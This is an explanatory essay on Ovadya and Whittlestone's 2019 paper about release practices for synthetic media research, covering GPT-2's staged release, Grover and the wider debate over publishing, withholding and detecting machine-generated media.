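# Ovadya and Whittlestone on release practices for synthetic media research

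## GPT-2, deepfakes and the dispute over open publication in 2019

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019) is a short paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone on how machine learning researchers should release work that others could use to cause harm. Ovadya was then at the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Whittlestone at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They posted the paper in July 2019, five months into a public dispute over OpenAI's decision not to publish its language model GPT-2 in full. They wanted a calmer discussion of the options and did not argue for a particular rule about when to publish.

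Synthetic media means audio, video, images or text generated or manipulated by technology, here mostly by machine learning. A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or audio recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. By mid-2019 the press had reported harm from such material. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited cases in which people used face-swapping tools to harass journalists, criminals used synthetic voices for financial fraud, and a spy allegedly used a computer-generated face. They also noted that once convincing fakes are possible, people can dismiss genuine footage as fake. Allegations of fakery had by then helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

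None of these cases involved machine-written text. Language models could write articles that seemed convincing on first reading, but people argued against releasing the models because of how others might use them later.

### What researchers shared, and why

Machine learning researchers were used to sharing nearly everything they made. Toby Shevlane describes this custom in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the field. Researchers publish a short conference paper and upload the code to a public site such as GitHub. If they built their own dataset, their colleagues expect them to share that too. Where training is expensive, they also upload the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run and modify the model.

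Another group can use the code to repeat the experiment, and the weights to check the reported performance without paying to train the model again. Ovadya and Whittlestone gave two broader motives for the norm: it spreads the benefits of research through society, and it speeds up science by letting researchers criticise and build on each other's work. Not everyone followed it fully, and Google and Facebook, for example, kept some datasets in-house. Anyone can download a file that is published for colleagues to download, but Shevlane found that risk to society had no specific role in these arrangements.

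### The comparison with computer security

The idea of borrowing from computer security was at least a year old when the paper appeared. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether researchers should sometimes withhold security-relevant findings or delay publishing them. Their precedent was the practice now usually called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a serious software flaw tells the developers first and goes public once they have had a chance to fix it. The report had 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford.

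Brundage and colleagues deliberately suggested mechanisms to study rather than a rule. These included risk assessment before publication, selective sharing among trusted organisations, and commercial services that let customers use a model without seeing its technical details. They also warned that companies should not use concerns about misuse as a pretext for ordinary commercial secrecy, which OpenAI was suspected of doing a year later.

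The disagreement was already visible that August in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*. Brent Hecht, a professor at Northwestern University, argued that researchers should publish potentially harmful work and discuss in the same paper what technologies or policies might limit the damage. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who both co-wrote the February report, thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish. Scharre gave the example of a finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Several experts told Axios that responsible disclosure could serve as a model, which might mean delaying publication until a countermeasure was ready.

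### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text for a page or more, often coherently, though it sometimes took several tries. The largest of the four versions had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, some code for generating text and the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded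 that other groups had the skill to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-2. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had urged the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The same person described withholding it as partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication norms (the field's shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom) some years before stronger models made the change urgent. In January 2019, Google researchers had also described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application of their own work, which made OpenAI's staff keen to frame the subject first. These aims make the release harder to judge, because it could count as a success even if GPT-2 turned out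 to be fairly harmless.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' response to the decision as largely negative. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recorded that some commentators suggested the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

In early March OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups, hosted a dinner on the question. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported the results in April in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* In a survey of 20 researchers, which they called unscientific, some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some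 favoured sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed, however, that any restrictions should follow common standards. Leibowicz and colleagues also doubted how far the security analogy applied, since few software bugs are as widespread or as structural as the arrival of synthetic video, and nobody can patch public trust in what people see and read as a vendor would patch a bug.

OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" until May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version and said that larger ones would follow as it learned more. (Its early posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models, such as 117 and 345 million.) It reasoned that many groups could already train a model as capable as this one. It also released a large collection of GPT-2's outputs to help others study how to detect them, and offered the unreleased versions to selected partners.

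OpenAI partnered with four research groups. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on statistical detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the contract. Partners could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Negotiating these terms took a good deal of work, even with only four partners.

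In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news, and withheld its largest version from the public. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had used free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000.

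According to Shevlane's interview with Leahy, OpenAI's Jack Clark described the potential misuses to Leahy in more detail than the company had made public, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but that the field needed a habit of caution before it built more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. It later proved much weaker than OpenAI's original, so keeping it private withheld little from the public. His decision is better evidence that an appeal to norms can persuade someone than that it can stop a capable model from spreading.

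When Ovadya and Whittlestone posted their paper in July, OpenAI had publicly released only the two smaller of GPT-2's four versions. It had not published its partners' results, and nobody had yet put an equivalent of the full model online. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited the GPT-2 research as an example of what language models could do and listed staged release as an option, but they did not discuss OpenAI's decision by name.

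Larger versions of GPT-2 began to appear within weeks, despite OpenAI's delay. On 20 August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. It said that no one had yet published a model of the largest size and that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They had used about $500,000 of donated computing, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output users could control more easily.

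OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. It said it was keeping to its original plan to give the field a complete test case, but a staff member acknowledged to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest version. Several companies, including Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, had chosen not to release larger models ahead of OpenAI.

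### What OpenAI found by November 2019

The most concrete evidence came from Cornell's tests of whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In the first, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had each size of the model write 20 continuations of a real New York Times article, then picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected texts from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, which Solaiman and colleagues described as statistically similar to the rating for real Times articles. An earlier result from the same researchers had shown a wider gap, with one cohort rating GPT-2's text credible 72% of the time and real Times articles 83%. In both cases a person had chosen the best samples, so the tests measured how credible GPT-2's output could be if a propagandist took the time to select it.

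A second test removed the human editor. A program cleaned up 300 stories from each model, all starting from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On the resulting ten-point scale, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The last two scores did not differ significantly, and OpenAI cited the small gap as a reason to release the largest model. The 774-million version was already public, so this argument concerned only the extra risk of releasing the largest model. The readers' comments were less reassuring, because many readers noticed errors and explained them away.

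Detection worked fairly well under test conditions. OpenAI's classifier identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy on a balanced set of 5,000 human and 5,000 generated passages, each several hundred words long. Accuracy fell to around 90% at about 70 words. When synthetic text is rare, a balanced test understates the share of flagged text that is genuine. If 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website were synthetic and the detector erred 5% of the time in each direction, it would catch 95 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine articles. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

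OpenAI's staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff found a few explicit plans but no sign of anyone writing code to carry them out. They said they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

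The record of these quiet months does not show whether OpenAI had overreacted or its caution had paid off. The full model was unavailable for most of the period, so an absence of attacks using it would be expected both if the delay had worked and if hardly anyone had wanted to use it for harm. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparable model released in full at the start and monitored in the same way. The closest case was the Brown students' copy, which had been online for less than three months when OpenAI reported.

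The smaller versions of GPT-2 had been public since February and May, and the lack of visible abuse led Solaiman and colleagues to conclude that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. This is some reason to think the original alarm about spammers and pranksters was excessive. It is very weak evidence about capable states, which could have trained their own model and had no reason to discuss it on a forum.

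## The paper's account of harm and its menu of release options

Ovadya and Whittlestone begin with how research can lead to harm. They focus on "mal-use", their word for misuse by people who intend harm. They divide the danger into three hazards, loosely following a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A product hazard arises when research yields software that people can use for harm without modifying it. It mainly helps attackers who have little skill, or who hack and deceive for fun and would not put in much effort. A data hazard arises when research yields detailed material, such as model weights, training data or code, that takes further work to use for harm. It helps attackers who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. An attention hazard arises when discussing an idea alerts people to a harmful use. For example, a criminal may not have thought of using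 a cloned voice for phishing until a researcher or reporter mentioned it.

Reducing one risk can increase another. If researchers keep quiet about voice cloning, fewer criminals will think of it. But phone companies may not make caller numbers harder to fake, and technology platforms may not build detectors, until the public starts to worry. Reporters face a similar choice. Columbia Journalism Review cited the paper when it discussed how the press should cover DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The Review suggested that journalists may need to delay some stories and link sparingly.

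Ovadya and Whittlestone give no rule for choosing between silence and warning. The choice depends largely on whether attackers already have the idea. Criminals were already using synthetic voices for fraud by July 2019, so silence about that use had little benefit by then.

### The path to harm

Ovadya and Whittlestone then follow a new capability through three stages, which they call awareness, deployment and sustained use. Voice cloning is their running example.

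At the first stage, attackers have to notice the capability and believe it would help them. A group that already edits voice clips for political ends is more likely to notice a voice cloning demonstration than one that has never worked with audio. They may also have to persuade whoever controls the money. For example, a scammer might need to convince a superior that voice cloning is worth the cost, which is easier if an authoritative outsider vouches for it.

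Five things affect how hard deployment is. The first is talent, meaning whether the attacker needs a machine learning expert, an ordinary programmer or no specialist at all. Reproducibility is how easily someone could rebuild the system from the published papers, code and models. Modifiability is how easily someone could remove a built-in protection, such as a consent check. "Slottability" is how well the capability fits into an existing operation, as a better voice would fit into an established phone scam. The last is the environment. In the United States in 2019, for example, callers could easily fake a number so that a call seemed to come from a relative.

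Synthetic faces had recently passed this stage. Researchers had been able to generate fairly convincing ones for well over a year before websites let anyone produce them instantly. People who create fake accounts could then use these faces without changing anything else about how they worked. The faces also had no original for a reverse image search to find, so they avoided a check that can expose photographs stolen from real people.

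Sustained use depends on what attackers gain from a method. They may give it up if others detect it quickly or if they cannot tell whether it is working. Fraud is therefore probably more likely to persist than propaganda, because fraudsters know how much money they made, while propagandists rarely know whether a fake changed anyone's mind.

The emphasis on sustained use suits repeated crimes better than single events, where a method needs to work only once. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) imagined a market manipulator who could make hundreds of millions of dollars by fooling automated trading software for a fraction of a second.

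### The two ratchets

A capability becomes harder to control as it moves along this path, because wider access can rarely be undone. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, and because of it they reject the argument that a technology is probably safe if nobody has misused it yet. Such a technology could be anywhere on the path. Attackers may have tried it and found it useless, or they may be waiting for someone to make it easier to use.

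Their example is Face2Face, a 2016 technique that changes a person's expressions in a video in real time. Three years later, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, and few criminals could have hired AI engineers to do so because companies were competing for them. The lack of misuse therefore showed little about what would happen if an app appeared. The same reasoning implies that a lack of misuse is stronger evidence once a tool has been cheap, easy to use and well known for years.

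In the disinformation ratchet, a less direct danger, a group uses synthetic media to win political power, then uses that power to control what people hear and weaken efforts to stop it, which makes its next campaign easier. Ovadya and Whittlestone think such indirect harms may matter more in the long run than individual frauds. They describe the general pattern as a fairly common route from democracy to authoritarian rule, but they cite no case in which synthetic media drove it. Both ratchets are part of their argument for delaying access, which might give society time to build defences before anyone could entrench themselves this way.

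### Four difficulties with restricting research

Ovadya and Whittlestone did not think release practices were necessarily the most important protection. What researchers choose to study also matters, as does the kind of work that funders, journals and employers reward. But much machine learning research produces general capabilities, so researchers cannot simply choose to build only the beneficial ones.

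They also admit four difficulties with limiting access:

- Two harmless-looking pieces of research can become dangerous when someone combines them (the composition problem).
- Research often advances in small steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous (the slow drip problem).
- The legitimate goal of a field may itself be a weapon. A program that converses convincingly could support people or manipulate them on a large scale (the conflation problem).
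- Some researchers may ignore an agreement to hold back and gain a competitive edge (the defector problem).

Ovadya and Whittlestone do not solve these problems, but they argue that release practices that slow attackers' adoption of new technology could still reduce harm substantially. This claim is modest, and it means that a restriction's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

### What the paper borrows from other fields

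The first model is biosafety, the safe handling of infectious microorganisms in laboratories. Microbes are assigned to risk groups, each with its own level of precautions. Researchers can handle the lowest group on an open bench, while Ebola, in the highest, requires special clothing and entry through an airlock. Bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define the levels, a safety officer enforces the rules inside the laboratory, and outside auditors check compliance, usually at random times.

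Biosafety mainly guards against accidents, while biosecurity also covers theft and deliberate misuse. Biosafety is therefore more useful to machine learning as a model of graded precautions and clear responsibility than as a way to stop a determined attacker.

Ovadya and Whittlestone take coordinated disclosure from information security, along with the organisations that manage it, such as computer emergency response teams. They also note the field's broader habits of working out which information an adversary would find most useful and designing systems that are secure by default.

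The third model is the institutional review board, which protects the human subjects of research. A board exempts studies with minimal risk, gives a faster review to those with slightly more, and examines the rest in full. It draws on outside experts and members of the community, and it can suspend a study it has already approved. For machine learning, case-by-case review would be weakest against the composition and slow drip problems, because a reviewer who looks at one paper at a time may never see the combination or the trend.

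Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that a field's existing practices may not be widely followed and may do more harm than good. They did not assess whether any of the practices they list work, so these are candidates that have not yet been shown to succeed in machine learning.

Ovadya and Whittlestone draw on the three fields to derive six components that machine learning may need: a set of release options, a rubric for choosing among them, a process for applying the rubric to each case, coordination over who decides and who gets access, training, and organisations to manage the system. They develop only the release options, so the paper describes what a lab could do with a risky model, but not how much risk should prompt it to act or who should decide.

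### The release options

The options vary along three dimensions. The first is content, or what a lab releases. A lab could publish a system that anyone can run, or one that others can modify. It could release only some of the parts, such as source code, training data or a weaker version of the model. It could also release only a paper, with more or less detail, and it can choose how fully to describe ideas for harmful uses.

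Timing is the second dimension. A lab can release at once, set a later date that leaves time for defences, or review its decision at intervals, such as every two months. It can also wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating the work, or use staged release, as OpenAI was then doing with GPT-2.

The third dimension is distribution, or who receives the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list three arrangements between release to the general public and release to nobody. People can apply case by case, possibly agreeing to conditions on use. People or organisations can pass an audit that clears them for all material at a given safety level. Research groups can also form their own trusted circles with shared repositories.

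Ovadya and Whittlestone add safeguards for products that imitate real people. A company can require consent from the person imitated, limit the system to particular faces, and avoid designing its output to escape detection. It can also embed a watermark that records how a file was made or altered, and keep a central record of every alteration for others to consult. They recommend using several such measures together because none is reliable alone.

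Later evidence supports that caution. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in technical tests that basic edits can often strip a watermark from content.

Releasing detection tools also carries a risk. Leibowicz and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that anyone who can query a detector without limit can keep altering a fake until it passes. Even against a detector that is 99.9% accurate, this would take about 1,000 versions on average. Detectors also struggled with unfamiliar material. In a competition that Facebook funded, the best entry on videos from real users was right only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

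Some developers were already using some of these options. Google said that before sharing research it reviewed the potential for abuse, considering how the benefits compared with the harms, how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk. It did not specify how much risk would be too much. The researchers behind Face2Face kept their code private, and others released code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use. Matthias Niessner, who co-created Face2Face, also co-founded Synthesia, a London synthetic video company that at the time worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases so that they could not just upload a recording of someone else.

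### An illustration with a voice-cloning model

In a hypothetical example, a university lab has built a model that can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. Three attackers might want it, one at each of three skill levels that Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish. An intelligence agency employs its own machine learning researchers. A phone-fraud gang has one programmer, who can adapt other people's models but not invent new ones. A teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate can use only apps and websites.

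The lab can do little about awareness, since criminals already know about cloned voices, but it has more influence over deployment. The gang already has callers, targets and a way to fake phone numbers, so a working model is almost all it lacks. With one, the gang would soon see whether the calls brought in more money.

On content, the lab publishes its paper and some recorded samples but withholds the weights and training code. It also runs a website where people can clone their own voice after reading a set sentence aloud, and it watermarks the results. On timing, it reviews its release decision every two months and meanwhile warns banks and phone companies. On distribution, it sends the weights only to detection researchers who apply and accept its terms.

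| Choice | Attackers it slows | Attackers it does not slow |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights and training code | The gang and the teenager, who cannot rebuild the model from a paper | The agency, which can train its own version |
| Requiring a spoken sentence on the website | The teenager and the gang, unless they can get the victim to read it | The agency, which does not need the website |
| Watermarking the website's output | The teenager, if the classmate's school or a platform checks the file | The gang, whose victims hear the voice over the phone |
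| Reviewing release every two months | The gang and the teenager, while the lab continues to withhold the weights | Any of the three, once the weights are public |
| Sending weights only to approved researchers | The gang and the teenager, unless a copy leaks | The agency, if it can break into a researcher's computer |

A skilled hobbyist with no bad intentions could undo much of this. Leibowicz and colleagues describe an imaginary student who adds a researcher's published code to a free video editor to make funny clips, which also makes the code available to propagandists and bullies. In the lab's case, someone like her might rebuild the model from the paper. The lab could leave out more detail to prevent this, but that would make the work harder for other scientists to check.

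The lab can close an abusive user's account on its website, but it cannot recall weights that it has sent out. Sharing weights with even a few trusted people therefore carries a risk that a hosted service does not.

### The recommendations

Ovadya and Whittlestone end with three groups of recommendations. The first is to understand the risks better. They want researchers to agree on common terms and to work with specialists, such as misinformation experts, to map threats and possible remedies. They want these maps to address researchers' worries about exaggeration. They also ask for ways to discuss the risks safely, because they are concerned about attention hazards.

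The second is to build a community that can judge the effects of research. This would involve regular workshops on release, contact with people the technology has already harmed, and assessments of positive and negative impact in papers and proposals.

The third is to fund institutions. Individual researchers often lack the expertise to judge a hazard, so outside experts should be available to help, perhaps for pay. Researchers also needed a better way to vet people who asked for sensitive models. At the time, they often just Googled the applicant's name. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that good procedures could make research more open, because organisations were already deciding on their own to withhold results and might share more if they could do so safely.

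Later in 2019, MIT Technology Review published Ovadya's *Making deepfake tools doesn't have to be irresponsible. Here's how*. Unlike the paper, the article was a call to action, and it demanded more of developers. Ovadya rejected the excuse that toolmakers can do nothing about misuse. Ovadya called the claim that someone will build the technology anyway "not entirely false", but argued that how and when it arrives still matter.

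The article first advises vetting users or limiting what they can make. For general tools that many people will use, it proposes six measures. Consent checks, detectable output and hidden watermarks were already in the paper, and usage logs resemble the paper's central record of alterations. The article adds enforceable terms of use and clear disclosure that the material is synthetic. Ovadya thought the measures could help even with open-source tools, because many attackers would not know how to remove them.

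The article also argues that funders and developers should refuse to support a tool whose makers do not at least try to reduce misuse, and that app stores should require the protections by default. It calls on people to criticise negligent toolmakers publicly, even colleagues or friends, and on companies such as Nvidia, Adobe, Facebook and Google to pay for research and free software that make the protections easy to add. Pressure on app stores and toolmakers would mostly affect attackers like the teenager in the example, who rely on consumer products. An intelligence agency could build its own tools, and Ovadya conceded that in many cases the measures might gain only a little time.

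### A disclosure ladder from 2026

Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposed a shorter menu for a different purpose. Navaie wants outsiders to be able to check claims that an AI system is safe, without forcing researchers to publish dangerous details or trade secrets. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to manufacture the drug.

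The proposal has four levels. At L0, researchers publish their code, evaluation methods and results, and their data where the law allows. At L1, they remove sensitive items, such as weights or details of attacks. At L2, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders. At L3, they announce that they are withholding something and release it once the risk has fallen. L1 mainly limits content, L2 distribution and L3 timing, so the levels don't form a single scale. The 2019 menu keeps these three separate, which makes it easier to describe a combination such as giving vetted researchers the weights now and the public a weaker version next year.

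Navaie, who does not cite the 2019 paper, goes further on who should decide. A committee of at least three people, including an independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert, must approve each restriction. It must record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether a milder restriction would be enough. It must also choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. A public log lists the members and the kind of material withheld. Outsiders can challenge the decision, which then goes to a new committee with at least half its members new to the case.

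This procedure specifies several components that Ovadya and Whittlestone only named, and it requires researchers who want to withhold work to justify doing so. It would take time and money, and a lab that adopted it alone could fall behind competitors that did not. Navaie tested a scoring rubric for the wider code on eight published papers, but has not run the planned trial with a journal, funder or laboratory.

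## The case for openness and the case for more caution

Many researchers doubted that labs should withhold work at all, because defenders might need the same tools as attackers. Experiments with Grover, a fake-news generator presented in May 2019, supported this view.

### Grover as a weapon and a detector

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles. A user supplies a headline, a date and the name of a news site, and Grover writes an article to match. This gives a propagandist more control than GPT-2, which only continues a piece of text. Paid readers rated how trustworthy articles seemed on a scale from 1 to 3. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 on average, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover was worse at imitating reputable news.

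Grover was also the best at detecting articles it had generated. The team trained each detector on 5,000 Grover articles and a large set of real news articles, then tested whether it could tell the two apart. Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors.

The likely reason is that a language model leaves traces when it picks each next word. If it picks freely, odd choices build up and the text drifts away from normal English. If its users restrict it to the most probable words, the text lacks the occasional unlikely word that a person would use. A detector built from the same model can better estimate which words were excluded, and so detect their absence.

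Size explains part of Grover's lead. The 92% figure comes from a detector with 1.5 billion parameters, while the rival detectors had at most 355 million. On articles from the largest Grover model, a 355-million-parameter Grover detector was right 79.5% of the time and a GPT-2 detector of the same size about 70%.

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, defended the release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He thought the danger was limited because Grover could not sustain human quality over a whole article and needed a lot of human direction. The largest version had cost only about $35,000 to train, including $10,000 for gathering the data, so a serious propagandist could build a bigger one. Researchers working on defenses needed the weights to study attacks and to turn the generator into a detector. Zellers considered letting researchers query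 the model without seeing its weights, but he expected that this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper defensive work.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that defenders can gain a good deal from a weaker generator, which a lab could release while holding back its strongest. Grover reached 92% accuracy only after training on thousands of articles from the same generator that the attacker used. With few such articles, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%.

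Zellers's team similarly published the code and the smaller models, but at first sent the largest only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received it. Zellers was not satisfied, because checking every applicant took time and the team had set the rules in what he called a "completely unilateral" way. Another group with a stronger model might choose different rules. He wanted the field to set shared norms, and suggested that reviewers could study a small version of a risky model and vote on whether to release the full one.

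### Futility, publicity and gatekeeping

Other critics thought OpenAI's restraint was pointless. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton (2019), who had trained a network to fake product reviews in 2015, accepted that machine-written text carried risks. But he considered GPT-2 an ordinary advance that any of dozens of labs might have made within a month or two, so he saw no benefit in withholding it. He also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage, but allowed that its staff might be sincerely worried.

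A reader replied that OpenAI only hoped to gain time, but Lipton was not convinced. He was partly right about timing. Grover matched GPT-2's size after about three months, but the first public copy of the full GPT-2 appeared after about six. The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is harder to settle, and it has little bearing on the risk, since a lab can want attention and still be right about a danger.

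The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worried more about precedent. It noted that OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model but not academics, and had published only a short list of risks, which outsiders could not test. Private labs already had commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and EFF feared they would now feel freer to do so. It asked OpenAI to give the full model to at least academics.

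Formal rules could also exclude people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which drew on two workshops, warned that a system for controlling release might become "a site of gatekeeping". Newcomers from countries with little AI research might not know the rules, which could put them at a disadvantage. Rejected work might also move to a "black market", where it would get less scrutiny.

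The institute still favoured stricter norms. It thought few researchers would go underground, because their careers depend on recognised publications. Under one of its proposals, reviewers would score a paper's risks by severity and likelihood, and a high total could lead to rejection or further review. Publishers would keep a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons, to expose bias. The list could create an attention hazard by showing attackers which ideas reviewers found dangerous. Navaie's less detailed public log would reduce this problem.

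Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) defend openness in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* by comparing open models with closed ones. They note that people can also misuse widely available proprietary models on a large scale, so they want risk assessments to consider marginal risk, the harm that openness adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. They also argue that offering models only as hosted services concentrates power in a few large companies. But they do not consider openness sufficient, and they warn of "open-washing", in which a company advertises a model as open while withholding parts that outsiders need to examine it.

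Marginal risk is a reasonable standard, but it must include harm from abusers whom the developer of a closed model could have cut off.

### Why trust is harder to patch than software

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at Oxford, made the most developed argument for caution in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They agreed with Zellers that publication can help both attackers and defenders, and asked which side it helps more. They thought AI researchers had taken their answer too readily from computer security. For example, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because security researchers often wait only about one month.

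Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in every affected building. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help other countries protect themselves from it.

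Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one recent case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no software update can remove. Warning people to trust voices less may also make them doubt genuine calls.

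Partial defences exist, such as company rules that require staff to ring back before they transfer money. These measures spread more slowly than a software patch and protect fewer people, but they show that some social weaknesses are easier to defend than others.

EFF had made the same observation a year earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. It said the comparison with responsible disclosure was broken because no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to fake news. EFF argued that society had to learn of the danger and respond, and that delay would increase the risk as powerful institutions reproduced the work. This is a good argument for warning the public, but a lab can do that without publishing its weights. It is a better argument for giving access to academics, who need material to build detectors.

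### Who gains from publication

Publication makes the most difference to people who could not have got the knowledge another way. Shevlane and Dafoe call it counterfactual possession when an attacker or defender would have obtained the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it independently.

The attackers who gain most are in what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the research but not enough to produce it. In the earlier voice-cloning example, the phone-fraud gang is in this zone, while the intelligence agency is above it and the teenager below.

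Who gains from a release depends on what a lab publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train the model, and an easy-to-use tool would let even a teenager use the technology.

Shevlane and Dafoe weaken Zellers's argument about cost because they want researchers to consider all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable, such as a state that can spend $35,000 on its own model. They apply the same reasoning to defenders. Facebook employed many AI researchers and might have made the relevant discoveries itself, so publication would have helped it less than a newspaper or a small website.

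An attacker might also get the knowledge because another lab publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every lab could justify publishing by saying that another lab would do it anyway. This is a sensible norm, but a lab that follows it can misjudge the effect of its own choice. If a rival is certain to publish next month, holding back delays attackers by only a month.

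They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. The Grover team had found that Grover articles selected for passing the detector were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch cloned voices, a phone company might have to monitor private calls and pay for a great deal of computing, and it might flag some genuine conversations as fake.

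Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They offered a framework and examples but no measurements. They also left out the wider benefits of open research, such as economic growth and public oversight of labs, so a paper that harms security could still be worth publishing.

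The criticism applies only partly to Ovadya and Whittlestone, who had borrowed from biosafety and review boards as well as computer security. They had also noted that public information sometimes helps attackers more than defenders, and cited spam filtering, where defenders reportedly still depend on secrecy. But the criticism weakens their case for coordinated disclosure and timed release, which depend on someone being able to use the delay to prepare. If no adequate defence is possible, the lab must either withhold the work indefinitely or accept the harm, and Ovadya and Whittlestone do not say how it should choose.

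### Work that should stay unpublished

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, took a stricter view, arguing that researchers have an ethical duty to refrain from some work, or from publishing it, when there may be no patch. He was astonished at how readily researchers had published advances in fake video.

Hagendorff gives two replies to the objection that someone else will do the work anyway. The first is that restraint spreads by example. His evidence includes studies of how solar panels and sustainable diets catch on, which is weak support for a claim about competing scientists. The second, stronger reply is that another group is not certain to make the discovery, so holding back can still prevent or delay it.

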